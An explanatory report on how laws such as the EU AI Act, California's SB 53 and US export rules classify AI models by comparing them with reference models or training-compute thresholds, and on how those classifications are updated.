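# How regulators classify AI models by comparison with reference systems, and how the classifications are updated

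## What it means to classify an AI model by comparison

Several laws sort AI models into classes and attach heavier duties to the upper ones. Under the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, every provider of a general-purpose AI model has some duties on transparency and copyright. Providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model, for short) also have substantial risk-management duties, according to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal study. A company that wants to sell a new large language model in the EU therefore needs to know which class its model is in, and so does the European Commission, the EU's executive.

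Nobody outside the company has used the model yet, so there is no record of its behaviour in the world to show whether it is harmless or could give real help to someone who wants to break into a hospital's computers. If the company means to publish the model for anyone to download, waiting for that record may make the duties harder to carry out, as EU lawmakers note in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 112*, one of the numbered paragraphs of reasons at the front of the Act. The company and the Commission do have a count of the computing that went into the model, perhaps some test scores, and a good deal of knowledge about earlier models, so they compare the new model with those.

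The reference model is the earlier or existing model in such a comparison. The broader term "yardstick" covers whatever a rule measures models against, whether a reference model, a numerical threshold or a set of tests.

Classifying a model by the harm it does, the obvious alternative, may be too slow. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to write, systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI's harms remain limited for most risks, and new evidence arrives slowly while the models improve fast. The report calls this an evidence dilemma, because a government that acts early may lock in rules that do not work, while one that waits for firm data may leave the public exposed.

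Testing before release fills only part of the gap. In 2025 several developers, who had better access to their new models than anyone else, tested them for the help they might give with biological weapons. The developers could not rule out that a novice would get meaningful help, and released the models with extra safeguards. The most direct experiment is an uplift study, which compares how people do at a task with and without the model. Such a study needs recruits, supervision and time, and its results apply only to that task.

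Earlier models are easier to judge than new ones because people have used them for months or years, researchers have scored them on the same tests, and some of their misuse has come to light. If a new model performs about as well as one of these, a regulator can use that evidence to help judge it before release with little effort. Even a regulator who could measure harm perfectly would need a reference point to determine what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, which is the amount a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose.

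### The basic terms

The technical definitions here follow Bengio and colleagues, except where a law sets its own.

An AI model is a computer program that processes inputs to make predictions, sort things into categories or generate something new, such as text. It is often the core of a larger product. A chatbot, for example, is a model with an interface and perhaps some filters around it. A model learns from data in a process called training, which has several stages. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's weights based on examples. The weights are the numbers inside the model that largely determine its output for a given input. An open-weight model is one whose developer has put the weights on the internet for anyone to download.

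Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten. For example, 10^25, which matters in EU law, is a one followed by 25 zeros.

A capability is something a model can do and how well it does it under given conditions. For example, a model that is weak at arithmetic on its own may do well with a calculator program. A benchmark is a standard, fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models. Benchmarks make models easier to compare, but their results alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evaluation gap".

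The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Large language models are a familiar example.

### Four kinds of comparison

Regulators compare a new model with a fixed number, the most advanced models at the time, one named system, or the model it was built from. Some laws use more than one of these comparisons.

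Even a fixed threshold rests on a comparison, because lawmakers chose the number with the models of their day in view and meant it to pick out the strongest. In the findings at the head of SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most powerful models, legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier of AI research without burdening smaller companies behind it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines a "frontier model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), the same figure is used in New York's RAISE Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, and a bill that Illinois had passed but its governor had not yet signed in June 2026.

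A the advantage of a fixed computing threshold is that a company can calculate for itself whether its model will cross it. Training on this scale takes planning, and developers set aside the computing in advance, so they can know the answer before training ends. However, developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same amount of computing, while the threshold stays where lawmakers set it.

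Regulators can also set a fixed threshold on test scores. In Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump told US agencies to build a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted in July that the order does not define that term. The White House finalised the accompanying testing framework in August but did not release it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed the models the framework covers among the things outsiders could not establish. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which earlier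 models, if any, officials had in mind when they set the threshold.

The EU's basic test differs in that it compares models with a reference that changes over time. A model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as recorded abilities at least equal to those of the leading general-purpose models. In a set of questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission ties systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or to others with an equivalent impact. On that reading, a model that ranks with the best in January may no longer do so by December, even if it hasn't changed. The EU supplements this test with a compute threshold, above which the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes training compute as one of the relevant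 "approximations" for what a model can do.

A model can match the most capable models without being dangerous, and lawyers can disagree about how far the Act allows for this. If a match were enough, even a model with near-perfect guardrails would be placed in the upper class. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues instead that high-impact capabilities are necessary but not sufficient, and that the model must also present systemic risk, which the Act defines separately as a risk of significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale. The wording of the European Commission's *Article 51* is hard to reconcile with this, because it puts a model in the class if *any* of the listed conditions holds, and high-impact capabilities are the first on the list. Recital 112 gives the narrower reading some support, since it leaves room for a provider to show that its model "exceptionally"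 presents no systemic risk, though that word suggests lawmakers expected few such cases.

US medical device law, which also covers medical software built on AI, compares a new device with one named product, called the predicate device. According to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *510(k) Premarket Notification*, a manufacturer can bring a device to market by showing that it is as safe and effective as one already lawfully on sale. A device that resembles its predicate takes on the predicate's class and requirements, while one that the agency finds not equivalent goes into Class III, the strictest, as the FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014) explains. Resemblance has the opposite effect in Europe, where a general-purpose model that resembles the leading models gets heavier duties. The effects differ because the leading models represent the greatest ability on the market, and perhaps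 the greatest risk, while a predicate is a product whose risks the agency already has rules to control.

Classifying general-purpose models against a single named reference model is so far only a proposal. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) describe a method for identifying high-impact capabilities. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model on legal, policy and risk grounds, and that choice would determine the cut-off score. The researchers recommend updating the approach every six months. The July 2026 text of the AI Act does not name a reference model.

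The last comparison is between a new model and its parent. Developers often make a model by training an existing one further, and a regulator then has to decide whether the result is the old model, which already has a class, or a new one, which needs its own. A substantial modification is a change large enough to require a new assessment, and each law sets its own test for it. In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report when it deploys a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. It must also add the computing it uses for further training to the original total. If the first training run took 8 × 10^25 operations and the developer later uses 3 × 10^25 more on the same model, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, and the law now covers a model it didn't cover before. Regulators could look at behaviour instead of computing, and the Commission's Joint Research Centre has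 published an outside study on treating modified models as new ones when their behaviour changes (JRC, 2025).

A parent can also be the named reference. The FDA treats some modified devices as new devices, and the manufacturer may then compare the modified version with its own earlier marketed product.

The table shows four of these rules, taken from legal texts and guidance published by the European Commission, the Federal Register, AGORA and the FDA.

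| Rule | Who classifies | By what comparison | With what consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider, who notifies the Commission; the Commission can also designate a model | The most advanced general-purpose AI models, with a presumption above 10^25 FLOP | Risk-management duties on top of those on transparency and copyright |
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | The Director of the National Security Agency, in consultation with other officials | A threshold on classified tests of cyber capabilities | The developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access before other trusted partners get the model; the order creates no licence |
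| SB 53 (California) | The developer, who applies the law's definition to its own model | A fixed number, 10^26 operations, including further training of a parent model | Transparency reports and incident reports; developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| US medical device law | The FDA | A predicate device | The predicate's class and requirements if the two are substantially equivalent; otherwise Class III |

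### Two kinds of update

When a classification goes out of date, regulators can either reclassify that model or change the reference systems with which all models are compared.

The first way leaves the general rule unchanged. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a single model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the systemic-risk class, and the provider can later ask it to reassess. A looser example is a US change in the treatment of particular models, which involved no formal class. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told the developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not screen out foreign users at short notice and switched both off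 worldwide. Two weeks later, the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5, in a letter that did not mention exemptions for Fable 5. Neither letter set a threshold for other companies' models. Mayer Brown raised the possibility that the department might later set a new general standard by publishing a control with technical parameters that apply to every developer.

Under the AI Act, the Commission can amend the Act's thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

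The two methods affect different sets of models. Suppose a model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above the EU's threshold. If the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26, the presumption of high-impact capabilities would no longer cover that model or any other between the two figures, even though the models themselves had not changed. The Commission could still find that one of them had such capabilities. If the Commission instead reassessed this one model at its provider's request and removed it from the class, the others would remain in the class.

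A standard based on the most advanced models also changes without any official decision, because each new leading model raises the level that the next one has to match. Anyone who applies the EU's definition therefore needs a current record of what the leading models can do. A regulator using a year-old record will put models in the upper class even though they no longer match the leaders.

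## Choosing the system to compare with

Lawmakers, officials and think tanks have used or proposed five references for classifying a new model: the most advanced models of the day, the best model anyone can download, one named model, the developer's own strongest system, and what people can do without AI. The choice of reference can determine whether a model is in the upper class.

### The most advanced models of the day

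Under Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the "most advanced" general-purpose models, going by what those models are "recorded" as being able to do. Recital 111 repeats this definition.

This test ranks models against each other. The strongest model in the world always matches itself, so at least one model always passes, even if it is harmless. But if ten models might all be able to help with a serious cyberattack, a strict reader of the definition would count only the best one or two.

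The Act refers to the "most advanced" models in the plural, which suggests a group, but it doesn't give the group's size, and matching the top three is harder than matching the top twenty. A model may also lead in mathematics and be mediocre at finding software flaws. The definition leaves open whether it has to match the leaders at everything, on average, or only in the capability that makes it dangerous. Recital 111 helps a little, since lawmakers wrote that the tools and benchmarks for this assessment should strongly predict a model's generality as well as its capabilities and risk.

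Only "recorded" capabilities count, so a capability that nobody has measured can't serve as a reference, and a regulator may have no record of a model that a company keeps to itself. Lawmakers also accepted in the recital that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. The record of a leading model can therefore grow after release, which raises the threshold for later models even if no new leader has appeared.

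The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the international meeting at Bletchley Park, had used similar words, defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". It added that officials were still working to identify where the frontier was. The government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) gave the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as current examples. Gradient Institute (2023), an Australian research body, used much the same definition but added a condition about severe risks to public safety. Oddly, it concluded that ChatGPT did not qualify, even with GPT-4, which was among the strongest models on the market.

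*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the US think tank the Center for American Progress, used the same British sentence to describe the covered frontier models of Executive Order 14409, and called frontier AI "a moving relative benchmark". The order contains no such definition, and by 2026 the British wording covered a different set of systems than it had in 2023.

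### The best model anyone can download

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, chose open-weight models for comparison instead. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced a worldwide licence requirement for the weights of closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. The rule exempted open-weight models, as well as closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model.

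The Bureau justified the second exemption by arguing that anyone who wanted a model for an attack could download the best open-weight one for free, and would have no reason to steal a weaker one.

The legal test was more complicated, because it turned this comparison of power into a count of operations:

1. Find the most advanced published model, going by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks.
2. Work out how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods.
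3. Exempt any closed model whose training took fewer operations than that.

Suppose the answer at step 2 is 3 × 10^26. Closed models between 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 then need no licence. The Bureau also wrote that the number should not decrease with algorithmic improvements, so that exporters could rely on it. If a better method later cut the compute actually needed to 10^26, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10^26. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* noted that the scale could "float upwards" as developers published stronger models. Exporters could classify their own models with the help of official guidance, and the law firm suggested that those who found this difficult could ask the Bureau to do it.

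Counting operations made the exemption less accurate. The Bureau itself observed that closed developers had private methods that got more capability out of the same computing. A company using them might build a model stronger than the best open-weight one with fewer operations than the published methods needed. The exemption would cover that model even though it would be worth stealing.

At first the exemption would probably have made no difference. The Bureau knew of no open-weight model that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train, and the rule did not cover closed models below that figure anyway. Later it could have mattered a lot. A developer in any country could have shrunk the controlled class by publishing the weights of a strong enough model, and American officials would not have controlled when that happened.

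None of this happened. Exporters were due to comply from May 15, 2025, but that month the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule in November 2026 and confirmed that the Bureau had never enforced it.

### One named model

In 2026, policy analysts began to compare other models with a single product, Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic had disclosed in April that Mythos Preview had cyber capabilities it judged too dangerous for a public release. The company uses "Mythos-class" for a product tier above its Opus models. The tier has included Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos with reduced capabilities in cyber, biology and some other areas.

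The name Mythos soon came to stand for a level of danger. In *After Mythos*, a national security memo, Rosen and Covino write that it is only a matter of time before US adversaries have "Mythos-level capabilities". They also mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had shown similar cyber capabilities, which presumably makes it Mythos-level too, but they don't define the phrase or say how similar a model has to be.

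The Commerce Department's June letter restricting Anthropic's models covered only Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, not their successors or equivalents, according to the reportedly leaked text quoted in the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* (2026). Some reports suggest that a successor to Mythos finished training later that month and faced no export controls.

Making "Mythos-class" a legal category would require several more decisions. Somebody would have to choose the version and decide whether to test it with its safeguards on, since Mythos 5 and Fable 5 differ mainly in their safeguards. They would also have to choose which capability to compare. Mythos became famous for hacking, and a rival might equal it in biology while being much worse at hacking. Finally, they would have to choose the tests and decide how close a score must be to count as a match.

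A regulator could settle this by specifying a reference model, a set of tests and a cut-off score, much as Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU. Naming a model would be more practical than referring to "the most advanced models", because everyone would compare with the same system. But the regulator would need continued access to that model. Anthropic has already retired Mythos Preview, and researchers who develop a better test can run it on a retired model only if the developer brings the model back or has given someone a copy.

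### The developer's own best system

The strongest model in the world may be one the public has never heard of. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, estimates that in early 2026 the undisclosed models at top companies were about two months ahead of the public frontier. Staff use these models while engineers prepare them for release, which can take months. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later. One developer, Safe Superintelligence, has never released a model.

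The institute worries that foreign spies could steal such a model, or that an employee could misuse it, before the government knew it existed. Executive Order 14409 only partly addresses this risk. Its access period applies to models that a company plans to give to outsiders, although developers and officials can also discuss whether a model under development qualifies.

The institute therefore proposes comparing a new model with the best one its developer already has. A company would give the government access to the new model as soon as it matched or beat the company's current best on the order's classified benchmarks, whatever its stage of development. The government could do this by interpreting the existing voluntary framework broadly, or the president could make it compulsory for top companies. As an alternative to access, the institute suggests that companies report regularly, perhaps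 monthly, on what their best internal models can do.

A regulator that compares a new model only with the same company's previous best can get strange results. Suppose company A's best model scores 90 on a hacking test and company B's best scores 60. A new model from A that scores 85 doesn't trigger anything, while one from B that scores 61 does, even though A's is far more capable. The institute avoids the worst cases by aiming its compulsory version at top companies, and at models that the classified benchmarks would cover or probably cover. The comparison is good at giving early notice of a capability that the company did not have before. To get that notice, officials would also have to decide how often a company must test, because a model in training may beat the company's old record one week and its own record the next.

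### What people can do without AI

The remaining reference excludes AI models. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses it to define catastrophic risk. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the Act in July, and it was still a bill in December. Its definition includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help with a biological or cyber weapon and contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people in one incident. It excludes risks from information that anyone can already find, in much the same form, in a public source that isn't a foundation model. A foundation model is roughly what the EU calls a general-purpose AI model.

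A model does not create a catastrophic risk, as the bill defines it, by repeating a recipe found in a chemistry textbook. This exclusion doesn't apply if the only other source of the recipe is a rival's chatbot.

The exclusion affects which of a model's dangers the developer has to manage. It doesn't directly affect which models are "frontier models", because the bill defines those by a fixed amount of training compute. It does affect this indirectly, because the official who revises the compute threshold would have to aim it at models that present catastrophic risk.

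The definition may leave a gap, because in another part of it, help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", and an AI model could be the public source. A developer might argue that any help a free open-weight model gives is publicly available, and so compare its own model with another AI model, which the exclusion seems designed to prevent. Sources other than foundation models will also become harder to identify as models write more of the web.

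AI companies make a looser version of this comparison in their own safety policies. They typically assess how much a model would help people without much scientific training to acquire, make or use biological threats, "compared to other available resources", according to *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The result depends heavily on whether those resources include other AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers do not consistently specify which baseline they use.

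### The same model under each reference

Suppose that in December 2026 a company finishes a closed model exactly as capable as the best public model of December 2025. Training the new model took 2 × 10^26 operations. The best open-weight model is eight months behind the leaders, about the lag that Rosen and Covino give for China's AI sector, so it is somewhat better than the new model. Matching that open-weight model with published methods would take 3 × 10^26 operations.

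| Reference | Does it catch the new model? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| The most advanced models of the day | No, if a year is enough to fall behind them | A broad reading of "most advanced" |
| The best open-weight model, as in the AI Diffusion Rule | No, because 2 × 10^26 is less than 3 × 10^26 | A larger gap between open-weight and closed models |
| One named model | Yes, if the regulator named the best model of December 2025; probably not, if it named Mythos 5 | The regulator's choice of model |
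| The developer's own best system | Yes, if the company has nothing better | A stronger model elsewhere in the company |
| What people can do without AI | Yes, if it gives dangerous help that books, websites and experts don't | Better public information from other sources |

The model would be harder to exempt in the EU. Its training compute is 20 times the fixed threshold of 10^25 operations, so the law would presume that it had high-impact capabilities, and the provider would have to argue otherwise. This presumption would apply even if the model fell short of the EU's moving reference.

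### Fixed and moving references

Under the first two references in the table, the model avoids the extra duties because other models have overtaken it. Yet it can do everything that comparable models could do a year earlier. The main objection to a moving reference is that if those models were dangerous enough to need extra duties, it seems strange to drop the duties for this one.

A fixed reference has the opposite problem. If the line stays at the best model of December 2025, more models will cross it every year as methods improve and computing gets cheaper. Eventually the regulator will have to spread its staff over all of them, including models that small companies build for everyday purposes. There is still a reason to keep the line fixed if it marks a level of danger, since a regulator should not exempt a dangerous model merely because models like it have become common. Lawmakers have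 less reason to keep the line where it is if they chose it mainly to pick out the leaders of a particular year. A compute threshold can also be fixed or moving, since lawmakers could tie it to the largest training run so far.

The best defence of moving references is that a decision should depend only on the danger a model adds, known as its marginal risk. If attackers can freely download something better, restricting the model doesn't protect anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) applies the same idea to developers' safety frameworks, which it describes as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools". *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, also calls the approach generally sensible.

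The marginal-risk argument depends on who can use the better models. The AI Diffusion Rule counted only published models, which attackers can download and run without the developer's supervision, but the EU's definition makes no such distinction. If the most advanced models are all closed, with safeguards and some monitoring of users, a slightly weaker model that anyone can download may add a lot of risk. Marginal risk is therefore a much better argument for comparing with the best open-weight model than for comparing with the most advanced models in general.

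Defences may also improve in the meantime. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos through a programme called Project Glasswing, and Rosen and Covino think such programmes give defenders an advantage if the government shares information quickly enough for people to fix software flaws. A model that could break into many systems in December 2025 might then be able to break into fewer a year later. This argument works for software flaws, which people can fix in days or weeks, but it is much less convincing for biological weapons, because vaccines and other protections take far longer to develop and distribute.

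Another weakness of marginal risk is that small increases can add up. The LessWrong essay *Marginal Risk is BS* gives the example of ten companies that each increase the risk by 1% in a month, for a total of about 10%. If they keep this up for a year, and each month's increase builds on the last, the risk more than triples (1.1^12 ≈ 3.1), even though no company adds more than 1% in any month. A company can also make its marginal risk look smaller by releasing models more often in smaller steps, without slowing down.

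Competition can make this worse. GovAI found that some companies' safety policies let them lower their protections if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Once one company does so, a second has a reason to follow, and a third can cite both. Each may be right that its own decision changes little, but all of them end up less safe than they started.

One remedy is to limit how fast the risk may rise. The LessWrong essay raises this possibility, though its author had not seen anyone propose it. The limit would have to cover the whole industry, because otherwise ten companies could each raise the risk by the full amount. Another remedy is to compare each model with a fixed point as well as with its rivals. The Frontier Model Forum describes "static historical standards", which are risk thresholds that developers set at a specific point in time, as the alternative to marginal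 risk assessments. A pre-AI baseline is one such standard. It captures the total risk added by a series of small increases, because every model is compared with the same starting point.

That baseline will get harder to measure. Researchers can compare people who use the new model with people who have only the tools of 2023, but they will have to keep the second group from using AI, which is increasingly built into search engines and ordinary office software. After some years, regulators may have to rely on old measurements of what people could do without AI.

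## Screening models by training compute

Comparing a new model's abilities with those of a reference model requires a finished model and a lot of testing. Regulators in the EU, several US states and South Korea therefore start with the number of arithmetic operations used in training, a cruder measure that a company can estimate before training begins.

### Estimating the number

For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, the usual estimate is:

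C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (mostly the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model processes in training. If the model goes through the same text twice, those tokens count twice.

The six is about how many operations training takes per parameter for each token. Running the model forward to make a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working backward through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter then takes about four more.

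Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below the US states' threshold of 10^26. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both. The smaller model would cross the EU threshold with about 24 trillion tokens.

The other common method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reach. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has a peak speed of about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second. If 10,000 of them run at half that speed for 84 days, they perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same as for the larger model above.

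The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow providers to use either method. The guidelines are not binding, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. The Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. A company that estimates 9 × 10^24 in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

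### What counts as training

The formula covers a single training run, but developers also use compute to generate training data, test the model and train helper models. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Computing used for | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| The main training run (pre-training), fine-tuning, and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Yes |
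| Generating synthetic (machine-made) training data that the public can't access, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Tests of the finished model, including attempts to make it misbehave | No |
| Experiments that improve the model only through what the staff learn | No |
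| Training a larger "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from | No |
| Training helper models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. For the lower threshold of 10^23, the Commission counts only compute that directly updates the parameters. Companies that modify another provider's model follow a separate rule, based on one-third of the original model's compute.

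### The thresholds and the models near them

The EU's lower threshold helps providers determine whether a model is a general-purpose AI model. The Commission found it impractical to list every ability such a model should have, so it chose an indicative test, which a model meets if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The AI Act's recitals had suggested a billion parameters as a rough guide, and the Commission looked at how much compute developers typically used to train models of about that size. Its eight examples, which don't name the models, range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

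Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that an earlier working paper had proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the smaller models among its original examples were unrepresentative, because academic and other non-commercial groups had trained them purely for research. The test allows exceptions. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech isn't a general-purpose model even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

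Lawmakers probably based the 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic-risk models on the leading models at the time they were drafting the Act, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. Negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, estimates that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The start-up Inflection's own figure for Inflection-2 was right at the threshold.

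The US threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump has since revoked. The threshold was meant for future models. Heim and Koessler (2024) noted in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no developer had officially reported a model that large by July 2024. The first in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the threshold already covered existing models when California adopted it later that year.

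New York and Illinois use the same figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The model must also be a foundation model. An earlier version of the Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, describes a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The Illinois law and New York's amended RAISE Act take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

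South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The science ministry's threshold for "high-performance AI" is at least 10^26 FLOP, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains, and operators of such systems may have to manage risks throughout the system's life. Compute may not be the only criterion, because a draft safety notice added others based on risk, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

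| Threshold | Where it applies | Status in December 2026 | Models near it when officials chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | EU, general-purpose models | In use, as non-binding guidance | Commercial models with roughly a billion parameters |
| 10^25 | EU, systemic-risk models | In force | GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Inflection-2 |
| 10^26 | California | In force | None in October 2023, when the figure first appeared; Grok-3 by the time of California's law |
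| 10^26 | New York and Illinois | Take effect on January 1, 2027 | Same figure as California |
| 10^26 | South Korea | In force | Grok-3 and xAI's later Grok 4 |

These thresholds have not changed as training runs have grown. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26, so the EU threshold covered models at the frontier and the US threshold covered only models beyond it. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in September 2026, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26. The US threshold is a fifth of that amount, and the EU threshold is a fiftieth.

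### A filter for finding models to examine

Heim and Koessler made an early case for using compute thresholds as an "initial filter" rather than as a measure of risk. They argue that more training compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the correct answers. Researchers have found fairly regular relationships between compute and loss, known as scaling laws. A lower loss usually goes with greater ability, and greater ability usually means that misuse or failure can do more harm.

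None of these links is perfect. Some abilities appear to jump suddenly as the loss falls, and on some tasks larger models have done worse. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or power companies can withstand an attack. The two researchers agreed that compute is a very crude stand-in for risk. They were partly answering the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had questioned using it that way and warned that thresholds could soon become obsolete.

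Heim and Koessler concluded that crossing a compute threshold should lead to closer examination of a model. The company would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks, and the results would determine most of the safeguards. A regulator could require a few precautions immediately, such as protecting the weights from theft, but should let the company drop them if they prove unnecessary. The AI Act roughly follows this design, since a provider can try to rebut the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. But the Act imposes some duties to reduce risk from the start, and Heim and Koessler wanted the more detailed codes of practice to adjust these duties based on test results.

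A compute threshold that suits language models may not suit other kinds of models. Executive Order 14110 set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and the quality of their data matters much more. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a compute threshold made sense for these tools.

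### How many models cross the line

A filter is useful only if it leaves the regulator with a manageable number of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models would remain up to 2028. They projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assumed that 30 to 40% of it would go to training models for release. They then divided that training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023.

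The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total so far above 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Total so far above 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

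The first two rows are running totals, while the last counts only one year's releases, which exaggerates the contrast. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives a fairer comparison. About 22 new models cross 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028, while the number of models near the largest run stays at around 15 a year. The running totals may also overstate a regulator's work, since developers retire old models.

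Kumar and Manning tested their method on the years 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell inside their 90% ranges. But they had used data from the same years to build the forecast, so later counts are a better test. Epoch AI has identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP, the newest from about the middle of 2025. The forecast's medians were 23 for the end of 2024 and 45 for the end of 2025. The midpoint is 34, close to Epoch AI's count. However, Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models, and if most of them belong on the list, the forecast was too low.

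That list is too old to test the forecast for 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's 24 for the end of 2026, but both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

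The two forecasts cover a different set of models from the law. They include some models that are available only in China and some that generate only video and may not be general-purpose models. They also leave out modified versions of large models, though the companies that make these versions may take on duties of their own.

### Thresholds tied to the largest run

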